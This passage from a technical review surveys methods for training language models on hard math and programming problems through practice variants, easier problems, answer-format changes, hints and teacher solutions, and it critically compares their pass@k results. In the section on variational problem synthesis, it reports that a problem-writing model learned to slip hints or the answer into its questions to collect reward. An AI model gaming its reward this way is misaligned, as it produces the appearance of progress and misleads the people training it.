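Substituting $u=xe^x$ turns the integrand into $u/(u^4+1)$, and a second substitution, $v=u^2$, finishes the problem. Each substitution is standard, so the difficulty is in finding the first one and combining the two. The 3B model failed most often at these steps.

### AlphaProof's practice on olympiad problems

AlphaProof applied the same idea to much harder mathematics, with far more computation. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes a 3-billion-parameter network that suggests tactics, the individual steps of a Lean proof. A tree search tries several tactics at each point. Lean computes what remains to be proved after each one, and the search continues from the most promising positions.

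Before the network worked on any target problem, it was pretrained on 300 billion tokens, trained on 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib, and then trained in its main RL run on millions of problems that a model had translated into Lean from ordinary mathematical language.

For the hardest problems, Hubert and colleagues add what they call test-time RL, in which the system generates millions of variants of the target and learns from them. Some of these are special cases. On the Lean community's forum, Rute (2024) summarised an interview in which DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli described first trying a statement for even numbers, for rational numbers or for numbers below some limit. For example, the first problem of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) asks for every real number $\alpha$ such that

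$$\lfloor\alpha\rfloor+\lfloor2\alpha\rfloor+\cdots+\lfloor n\alpha\rfloor$$

is a multiple of $n$ for every positive integer $n$, where $\lfloor x\rfloor$ is $x$ rounded down. An easier variant might consider only rational $\alpha$, or only $\alpha$ between 0 and 2. Neither would prove the full result, but a method that works there might extend to it.

AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems at that olympiad. A separate geometry system solved one more, and their combined score was equivalent to a silver medal. Google DeepMind (2024) reports that people first translated the problems into Lean by hand, and that the systems took up to three days on a problem. Human contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

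In Lemmata's *alphaproof and the imo*, one critical reader thought the problems AlphaProof missed needed deeper understanding and more creativity than the ones it solved, and wondered whether its training only let it grind out straightforward proofs. AlphaProof did solve the problem contestants found hardest, but a problem that is hard for people may still have a proof that a computer can reach through many routine steps. Three solved problems are too few to settle this, or to show how much the variants contributed.

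### Separating practice from search

Larger benchmarks give a better idea of what each part of AlphaProof contributed. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on past IMO problems and on the Putnam, a competition for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. Budgets are per problem, and a TPU-day is one of Google's AI chips (a TPU) running for a day.

| Subject | Search, 2 TPU-minutes | Search, 12 TPU-hours | Test-time RL, 50 TPU-days | Test-time RL, 500 TPU-days |
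|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO algebra | 44.8 | 53.1 | 67.9 | 72.6 |
| IMO number theory | 38.6 | 61.3 | 70.3 | 75.7 |
| IMO combinatorics | 11.2 | 13.5 | 17.6 | 20.3 |
| Putnam algebra | 26.9 | 41.2 | 48.7 | 61.5 |
| Putnam analysis | 40.1 | 43.0 | 51.8 | 64.3 |
| Putnam number theory | 27.2 | 39.5 | 57.6 | 66.7 |
| Putnam linear algebra | 16.5 | 16.7 | 27.8 | 38.9 |
| Putnam geometry | 4.3 | 39.5 | 30.0 | 35.0 |

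Much of AlphaProof's performance comes from prior training. Before test-time RL, it solved nearly half of the IMO algebra problems with two TPU-minutes of search. Test-time RL then raised the solve rate in every subject except Putnam geometry, where it fell. The percentages for Putnam geometry are consistent with a set of about 20 problems, so the drop amounts to one or two problems.

Test-time RL outscored the longer search, but it used 100 or 1,000 times as much computation, and search was still improving in some subjects. In IMO number theory, a 360-fold increase in search added 22.7 points, and the next 100-fold increase, with test-time RL, added 9.0, so continuing the search might have done as well. Putnam linear algebra is better evidence that practice on variants helps, because the 360-fold increase in search added only 0.2 points and test-time RL then added 11.1. IMO algebra and Putnam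 analysis also improved more with test-time RL than with the extra search, despite the smaller increase in computation.

Test-time RL also involves a lot of search. AlphaProof measures search in simulations, each of which explores one more path through the search tree. In test-time RL, an attempt starts with 125 simulations and the number doubles after each failure, reaching 16,000 after seven failures. In the main training run, the number started at 250 and grew by 17% per failure, so reaching the same level would have taken 27 failures. A proof found late in test-time RL may therefore result as much from deeper search as from what the network learned from the variants. Running the same deep search with the network from before test-time RL would help separate the two effects.

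Test-time RL also helped more in some subjects than in others. Compared with the 12-hour search, 500 TPU-days of test-time RL reduced the share of unsolved IMO problems by 42% in algebra and 37% in number theory, but by only 8% in combinatorics, where AlphaProof was already weakest. It may have solved too few of the combinatorics variants to learn much from them. Combinatorics problems can also be awkward to express in Lean, which would make the variants harder too.

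AlphaProof's figures are good evidence that a system that practises on variants can solve olympiad problems it had missed in 12 TPU-hours of search. This is a gain in coverage over search with that budget, but practising on variants used much more compute, so it is uncertain how much of the gain a longer search would have achieved.

### Practice when nobody can check the target

LADDER's test-time stage and AlphaProof both had a way to check whether an answer to the target problem was correct. *Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov et al., 2026) tests whether training on variants still helps without such a checker. Its method, TTSP, trains Qwen3-8B, an already post-trained model, on one competitive programming problem at a time. The proposer and solver are separate sets of small add-on weights for the same frozen model.

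1. The proposer reads the target, along with some recent practice problems and the solver's success rates on them. It then drafts a new problem and a Python program that solves it.
2. It rewrites the problem to fit what the program really does, and writes test inputs. Python runs the program on these inputs to get the expected outputs.
3. The solver makes eight attempts at each practice problem and earns a reward for programs that pass every test.
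4. The proposer earns the same kind of reward as in R-Zero.

Each of the 50 training steps uses 16 new practice problems and 32 earlier ones, for a total of 19,200 solver attempts per target. The proposer and solver both keep learning, which should delay the shortage of suitably hard problems that a frozen proposer caused in SGS. Testing the solver on the target does not affect training.

Some practice problems are very close to the target problem. In the paper's example, the target is to find, for each number in a list, the largest greatest common divisor of any $K$ numbers that include it. One practice problem is to find each number's largest divisor that also divides at least $K$ numbers in the list. The two problems always have the same answers. The proposer could hardly have written this practice problem without already having found the main idea, and the solver only had to turn that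 idea into a program.

Yoshiyama and colleagues tested TTSP on 28 problems from LiveCodeBench v6, all released after Qwen3-8B's training data ended. They measured mean@8, the average share of correct programs among eight submissions. TTSP raised it by 35 percentage points without a checker to filter the submissions. Most of the gain came in the first ten steps, which suggests the model was learning to make more reliable use of what it already knew.

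But TTSP did more than make the model's most common answer more frequent. Yoshiyama and colleagues compared it with a vote, in which they ran many of the original model's programs on the target's inputs and chose the largest group that gave the same outputs. The vote did slightly better than TTSP when the correct programs formed the largest group. When they formed only the second-largest, the vote did much worse than before, and TTSP did better than the vote. Python supplies outside information, though only about the practice problems, which is why TTSP can succeed even when the most common answer is wrong.

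Yoshiyama and colleagues also applied checkers of different strengths to the final submissions, and TTSP scored highest with all of them. But the scoring rule favours TTSP when the checker is strong. If the checker rejects all eight submissions, TTSP keeps its score from an earlier point in training, while a method that doesn't train gets zero. This doesn't affect the 35-point gain, which was measured without a checker to reject submissions.

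### The nine hardest programming problems

The choice of targets limits what TTSP can show about coverage. Yoshiyama and colleagues sampled Qwen3-8B 512 times on each problem and kept the problems it solved at least once but less than 70% of the time. The original model had already solved every target at least once, so TTSP could not raise coverage with 512 attempts.

TTSP's results were very different for two groups of targets. On 19 of them, the original model succeeded in more than 10% of its attempts, averaging 38%. On the other nine, its success rate ranged from 1 in 512 to just under 6%, averaging 2.2%, and TTSP brought practically no improvement. The change on these nine was marginally positive with the weakest checkers and slightly negative with the strongest. If the 35-point gain is an average over all 28 problems, the 19 easier targets must have gained an average of about 52 points,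 which would take them to around 90%.

Yoshiyama and colleagues conclude that TTSP needs a model that already produces correct solutions fairly often, and that it fails when coverage of the answer is near zero. But coverage of the nine problems wasn't near zero by the standard of most pass@k studies. At the measured success rates, the original model would solve about three quarters of them within 128 attempts. By extrapolation, SOAR's starting model would solve only about a quarter of its hard MATH problems in the same number of attempts. TTSP therefore stopped helping at a much higher level of coverage than SOAR's model started with.

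As with SGS, the starting models may explain part of this difference. Qwen3-8B had already been through extensive post-training, so it probably had less to gain from general practice than SOAR's small Llama model. TTSP's practice may also not have covered the ideas that the hardest targets required. Unlike SOAR, TTSP rewarded its proposer only for difficulty, and the proposer couldn't have broken a problem down around an idea it lacked.

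Some of the difference could also come from the small sample. Eight submissions on each of nine problems make 72 programs, of which the original model would get one or two right. SOAR raised single-attempt accuracy by 1.4 points over its starting model, and a gain of that size would add one correct program here. A sixfold increase like SOAR's would add about eight, which should have been noticeable. The results therefore rule out a large improvement on these problems more convincingly than a small one.

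The results also don't show where practice stops working. Yoshiyama and colleagues divided the targets at 10%, and comparing the two groups can't show whether the benefit disappears there or fades gradually. They left out problems that the model had failed 512 times, which are the most relevant to whether RL can go beyond sharpening. They suggest that solving those would require outside information or a much stronger search.

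### Checkers, distance and repeated attempts

The three systems differ in what information the checker could provide about the target, how far the target was from what the starting model could already solve, and how many direct attempts at the target each system was compared with.

| Method | Checker for the target | Starting model on the targets | Comparison with repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
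| LADDER, 3B | numerical, used only to score the test | 1% of single attempts succeeded | 10 attempts |
| LADDER with single-target practice, 7B | numerical, used to detect success during practice | failed these questions after broader practice | 100 attempts |
| AlphaProof | Lean, which verifies every proof | solved between 14% and 61% of problems by subject in 12 TPU-hours | search with 1/100 or 1/1,000 of the computation |
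| TTSP | none during practice | solved between 0.2% and 69% of attempts, depending on the problem | every target solved within 512 attempts |

None of these comparisons gave direct attempts as much computation as practice on the variants used. This matters most when a reliable checker exists, because one correct attempt is then enough. TTSP is most useful when there is no such checker, and a model could produce the right program in 512 attempts but nobody could identify it.

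The lack of a checker may also explain why TTSP failed on its hardest targets. At the original model's success rates, a group of eight attempts at one of these nine problems would contain a correct program about 16% of the time on average. With a complete set of tests for the target, direct RL would therefore have had some correct programs to reinforce on most of the nine, perhaps without any practice problems. Yoshiyama and colleagues suggest adding the target to the practice set when a useful reward for it exists, but they haven't tested this.

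It is also unclear whether the practice has to be related to the target. Neither LADDER nor *Test-Time Self-Play* reports a run in which the model did the same amount of training on variants of one target and then attempted a different one. LADDER's 3B model improved greatly on integrals that its variants weren't based on, so general practice may account for much of the gain. But its 7B model had already practised on 9,000 general problems when variants of individual questions helped it solve three or four more questions. Those few questions are the most direct evidence from LADDER that practice aimed at one problem adds something, and a run with swapped variants would show whether the variants had to match the question.

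## Rewritten problems, hints and teacher solutions

Practice on variants works only if a proposer can write suitable problems. A trainer can also help a stalled model produce its first correct attempts by mixing in easier problems of the same type, putting the hard problem in an easier format, or supplying part or all of a solution. Comparing these methods helps show whether a model needs intermediate problems and how much of its progress comes from outside information.

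### Easier puzzles of the same kind

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested several remedies on a path-finding puzzle. The model gets a list of connections in a star-shaped graph and must write the path from the centre to a given endpoint. In the hard version, the graph has ten branches of ten nodes each. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never solved one of these during ordinary RL, so it had no reward to learn from.

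Three more elaborate methods also failed. VinePPO scores each reasoning step by sampling continuations before and after it and comparing how often they succeed. If every continuation fails, every step scores zero. The second method samples the continuations from a different model. Prakash and Buvanesh tried two models that solved about 65% and 85% of the hard puzzles. This gave at least half the steps a nonzero score, but the model being trained began to repeat characters and words. The third method encourages variety by rewarding a model for getting at least one of several attempts right. Either the output became degenerate or the model learned nothing.

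Changing the training data worked. When half the training puzzles had only five branches of five nodes, a model trained with ordinary RL also learned to solve about 85% of the hard ones. A model trained only on the smaller puzzles still solved about 65% of the hard ones.

Some easy puzzles didn't help. After practice with two branches of five nodes, the model often explored only two branches of a hard puzzle before answering. With five branches of two nodes, it could find the answer by looking up a single connection, and it never learned to backtrack. In both runs the average reward levelled off at about 0.5, because the model solved the easy half of the training set and none of the hard half. A mixture of all four sizes worked, so a trainer may not need to know in advance which easy problems are useful.

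The experiment shows that easier problems can restart learning on a stalled problem set when several changes to the algorithm can't. But the same search procedure solves graphs of every size, so transfer between them is much easier than between two competition problems. Prakash and Buvanesh leave open whether the result extends to mathematics or code. They also report success rates but no large-k test of the starting model, so the size of any gain in coverage is unknown.

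### Whether the easier problems have to be related

An easier problem might help because it leads towards a hard one or just because it is easier. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations using programming problems. They had GPT-OSS 120B, a large open model, write medium and easy versions of 1,012 hard problems. In one chain, the easy problem is to find the angle between two compass bearings, the medium one is to find the smallest sector that contains a list of bearings, and the hard one is to find such a sector at every point of a map, based on the directions of the routes leaving it. A comparison set had the same number of problems at each level of difficulty, but the problems were unrelated.

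Sancaktar and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base, a model that had only been pretrained, on each set. It learned to solve more of the medium and hard training problems when the set included the related problems. On separate tests of code and mathematics, the advantage was marginal and depended on the training schedule. It was clearest when training moved abruptly from mostly easy problems to mostly medium and then mostly hard ones. Results were less consistent with a gradual transition or an even mixture throughout. The researchers suggest that easy problems dominate the updates when all three levels appear together. They tested k only up to 10, so the study provides little evidence about coverage.

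This result weakly supports stepping stones, and it comes from one of the few experiments designed to isolate them. The comparison was demanding because the unrelated problems were more varied, and variety helped elsewhere in the study. For example, spreading 20,000 problems over four kinds of programming task instead of one improved results in mathematics and raised pass@10 on code. The hard problems may also have been too easy to show the full benefit. GPT-OSS, with its reasoning effort set low, solved them in 5% to 16% of attempts. Qwen3-8B-Base learned from hard problems alone, though slowly, so the experiment doesn't test problems on which direct RL gets no reward.

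### Changing the answer format

*Cog-DRIFT* (Chen, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) keeps the hard problem and makes its answer easier to find. One problem is to find the largest number of cells in a 9 × 9 board that can be cut along both diagonals without the board falling apart. The easiest version adds four options, 18, 21, 24 and 15, and the model has to write out the correct number, 21. The second version has ten options. The third reveals part of the answer, so an answer of 101 might appear as "1" followed by two blanks. The last is the original question. A problem moves up a level whenever at least half of the model's attempts at it are correct.

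Identifying a whole number from 0 to 999 takes about ten bits of information, but picking one of four listed options takes only two. Ordinary RL uses the known answer only to mark each attempt right or wrong. The new format puts most of this information in the prompt, so the model can work backwards from the options or guess. On the four-option versions, the starting model was right 33.8% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing, so many of the early rewards probably went to lucky guesses.

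Chen and colleagues began with 8,922 problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an already post-trained model, had failed 64 times. Many had missing information or wrong reference answers, so the researchers kept only the 958 for which GPT-5.4's most common answer matched the reference. The table gives single-attempt accuracy in percent.

| Model and training | Hard problems | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average of six tests |
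|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, none | 0.0 | 46.9 | 41.7 | 35.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO on the original problems | 6.4 | 31.9 | 27.3 | 33.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, Cog-DRIFT | 10.1 | 51.7 | 40.3 | 40.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, none | 0.0 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 13.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GRPO on the original problems | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 9.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Cog-DRIFT | 8.6 | 4.2 | 0.4 | 17.7 |

The Llama result is the clearer evidence that changing the format of hard problems can make them trainable, because direct GRPO produced no gain on them. With Qwen, direct GRPO produced more than half of Cog-DRIFT's gain on the hard problems, although it lowered performance elsewhere. Chen and colleagues suggest that Qwen improved because a few lucky successes had a large effect, or because Qwen models can improve even from uninformative rewards.

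A model that has seen an answer among the options might also remember it, so the other five tests are a better guide to what it learned. The largest gains on those tests were in science questions. In mathematics, Qwen improved on AIME 2024 but did slightly worse on AIME 2025. Its pass@128 rose by 3.3 points on each, but that is only one problem out of 30, which is too little to establish a gain in coverage.

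Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a model on correct solutions. Training on a single problem format barely changed its accuracy on a set of olympiad problems, but combining the four-option and partly revealed versions raised it from 15.7% to 18.4%.

### New problems with the same answer

Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@1*, rewrite problems to keep the model's attempts varied. Their method, variational problem synthesis, gives the model one of its own correct solutions and has it write a new problem that the solution would also solve. For example, a solution that finds the hypotenuse of a triangle with sides 5 and 12 could lead to a question about how far a ship is from its starting point after sailing 5 km east and 12 km north. The answer is still 13, so nobody has to label the new problem.

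The model trains on solving both the original and the new problems, and on writing the new ones. At first, it could earn a reward for writing any new problem that it sometimes answered correctly, so it learned to put hints or even the answer in the question. Liang and colleagues therefore reward only problems of intermediate difficulty.

They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, on the DAPO problems and compared the method with several controls. The table gives pass@32 in percent.

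| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average of six hard tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.2 | 34.6 | 35.2 |
| Plain RLVR | 52.5 | 42.4 | 44.6 |
| Longer RLVR, same number of training examples | 57.0 | 48.0 | 46.3 |
| RLVR with extra attempts at harder problems | 64.2 | 54.6 | 50.9 |
| Rewriting easier problems | 50.7 | 48.0 | 42.8 |
| Full method | 70.8 | 65.2 | 53.1 |

The full method beat plain RLVR by 18.3 and 22.8 points on AIME, or about six and seven problems. Extra attempts at the original problems accounted for more than half of that gain, and for about three quarters of the average gain across all six tests. The rewritten problems did more for single-attempt accuracy, which averaged 27.9% with the full method and 21.7% with the extra attempts alone. Liang and colleagues used AIME scores to choose which checkpoint of each run to report, so the AIME figures for all the trained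 models are probably somewhat high.

They also sampled up to 1,024 attempts per problem. On AIME, both plain RLVR and the full method stayed ahead of the starting model at every number of attempts. On MATH-500, the starting model overtook plain RLVR as the number of attempts grew, but it did not overtake the full method. This is better evidence of higher coverage than exists for most of the self-play systems.

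However, the method rewrites only problems that the model already solves in 12.5% to 50% of its attempts and discards those that the model always fails, so its results aren't evidence about stepping stones. The method's advantage seems to come from preventing the loss of variety that usually accompanies RL. The entropy of the model's outputs stayed roughly stable, while under plain RLVR it kept falling.

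### Starting from a partial solution

A hint can make the first success much more likely without changing the final question. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It solves the problem about once in 1,000 attempts, so 0.8% of groups of eight contain a success. If the prompt supplies the first five steps, the success rate rises to about 3%, and 22% of groups contain a success.

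Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) apply this idea in *QuestA* by adding partial solutions to the training prompts. They selected the 26,000 hardest of 220,000 problems, then kept those that the model solved in at most half of eight attempts even with the hint. Their starting model, Nemotron-1.5B, could already write long reasoning. *QuestA* reports that training raised its accuracy on tests without hints from 61.8% to 72.5% on AIME 2024 and from 49.5% to 62.3% on AIME 2025. The project page adds that pass@k also rose.

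These are large gains for a model of this size, but the written solutions contain steps that the model might never have found. Excessive hints can also make a model's reasoning less varied and lower its pass@k, as Fang and Shi warn in *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter*. They propose giving hints only at the critical steps.

*POPE* (2026) also starts some attempts from the beginning of a correct solution, and RL then reinforces only what the model writes after it. Its hard problems are ones that Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed 128 times, with up to 32,000 tokens per attempt. An earlier workshop version, *Learning to Reason on Hard Problems with Privileged On-Policy Exploration*, gives two reasons for this approach: complete written solutions make poor fine-tuning data, and mixing in easy problems can hurt because RL may sharpen the model on those and neglect the hard ones. The second reason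 seems to conflict with Prakash and Buvanesh's results, but their easy puzzles taught the search procedure that the hard ones needed, whereas easy mathematics problems often don't teach what hard ones need.

Learning to finish a solution doesn't necessarily teach a model to begin one. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PIVOT* with Survo, a puzzle in which the player fills a grid so that each row and column adds up correctly. Their student model, Qwen3-1.7B, solved about one hard puzzle in 2,000 attempts. They trained it with their own version of POPE, using openings from a stronger teacher, and it made no progress. With openings taken only from correct teacher solutions, it solved only 0.14%. When they also trained it to match the teacher's word choices in the opening, it solved 59%.

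In PIVOT, the paper's own method, the student writes the first 512 tokens, the teacher continues from there and corrects any mistakes, and the student finishes. Training covers both the final answer and the teacher's part of the text. The table compares the methods on mathematics, with Qwen3-4B as the student.

| Training | Survo, one attempt (%) | Hard mathematics, one attempt (%) | AIME 2024, pass@64 (%) |
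|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 5.0 | 83.3 |
| RL only | 0.05 | 20.7 | 83.3 |
| Fine-tuning on 5,000 teacher solutions, then RL | 39.8 | 8.8 | 83.3 |
| POPE | 0.03 | 22.1 | 83.3 |
| PIVOT | 72.9 | 23.1 | 83.3 |

On Survo, the student learned a method that it had almost never used successfully before the teacher supplied it. In mathematics, RL without a teacher produced about 87% of PIVOT's gain on the hard problems, even though the student had failed more than three quarters of the training problems eight times in a row. Eight failed attempts at a problem evidently don't reliably indicate that direct RL can't learn from it.

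One earlier approach lowered pass@64 on AIME, and none of the other methods changed it much. A variant of PIVOT solved one more problem on each year's exam. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that hints can make hard puzzles trainable, but not that hints raise coverage on competition mathematics.

### A few complete solutions from a teacher

Cai and colleagues combine RL with a few complete teacher solutions, which they give the student instead of hints. They call this method boundary-aware curriculum RL. They sample up to 256 solutions to each training problem with each of three random seeds, then sort the problems by the average number of attempts before the first success.

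| Band | Attempts needed for the first success |
|---|---|
| Easy | 1 |
| Medium | 2–8 |
| Hard | 9–32 |
| Frontier | 33–256 |
| Beyond | none within 256 |

A teacher model then writes solutions to a few problems from the two hardest bands, choosing those nearest the limits of 32 and 256 attempts. The teacher is instructed to include a check halfway through and at least one alternative approach. The student first trains directly on these solutions, then trains with GRPO on a suitable range of bands. If too many problems are too hard for the student, the range includes easier ones so that some groups still earn rewards. Cai and colleagues repeat this process three times. A round often uses 20 teacher solutions but can use up to 43, and each student gets between 60 and 103 in total.

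They tested five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, of which only Qwen2.5-7B was purely pretrained. Average pass@256 across AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500 rose by 9.8 points over the starting models, while plain RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The trained models solved 226 of the 538 cases in which a starting model had failed a test problem in all 256 attempts. They failed in 38 cases that the starting models had solved, and chance alone would rarely produce such a large imbalance.

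However, some of the starting scores are suspiciously low. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gets 9.2% on MATH-500 here, compared with 48.2% in Liang and colleagues' tests. Qwen3-8B solves no AIME 2024 problems on the first attempt and only 23.3% within 256 attempts, while Yang and colleagues measured 60.9% on a single attempt for the smaller Qwen3-4B with extended reasoning on. A short token limit or an unsuitable prompt could explain these gaps. If so, the students may have improved partly by learning to finish or format their answers. With Qwen3-8B, plain RLVR did better than the curriculum on two of the three tests at 256 attempts.

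The experiment also can't show how much RL contributed, because Cai and colleagues don't report results for a model trained only on the teacher solutions. A few dozen solutions might be enough to change how a model approaches many problems, and distillation can teach a student reasoning it rarely produces. The gain is therefore evidence for teaching and RL combined. It doesn't show that a model could achieve the same gain by writing its own practice problems.

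### Sources of new information

The table lists the outside information each method uses and the highest number of attempts at which its results were compared. For POPE, it reports the retest by Yang and colleagues.

| Method | Source of new information | Checker | Benchmark | Largest k | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier graphs, Prakash and Buvanesh | smaller puzzles from a program | correct path | hard graph puzzles | 1 | from 0% to about 85% |
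| Related code problems, Sancaktar and colleagues | easier versions written by a larger model | program tests | LiveCodeBench | 10 | marginal gain that depended on the schedule |
| Cog-DRIFT, Chen and colleagues | the known answer, shown among options or in part | final answer | AIME 2024 and 2025 | 128 | one more problem solved in each year |
| Variational problem synthesis, Liang and colleagues | known answers; the model writes the new problems | final answer | AIME 2024 and 2025 | 1,024 | pass@32 up 18.3 and 22.8 points over plain RLVR; ahead of the starting model at every k |
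| QuestA, Li and colleagues | parts of written solutions | final answer | AIME 2024 and 2025 | 32 samples per problem | accuracy up 10.7 and 12.8 points |
| POPE, retested by Yang and colleagues | openings of teacher solutions | final answer | AIME 2024 and 2025 | 64 | pass@64 unchanged |
| PIVOT, Yang and colleagues | teacher corrections during attempts | final answer | AIME 2024 and 2025 | 64 | at most one more problem solved in each year |
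| Boundary-aware curriculum RL, Cai and colleagues | 60 to 103 complete teacher solutions per model | final answer | AIME 2024 and 2025, MATH-500 | 256 | pass@256 up 9.8 points on average; plain RLVR −0.5 |
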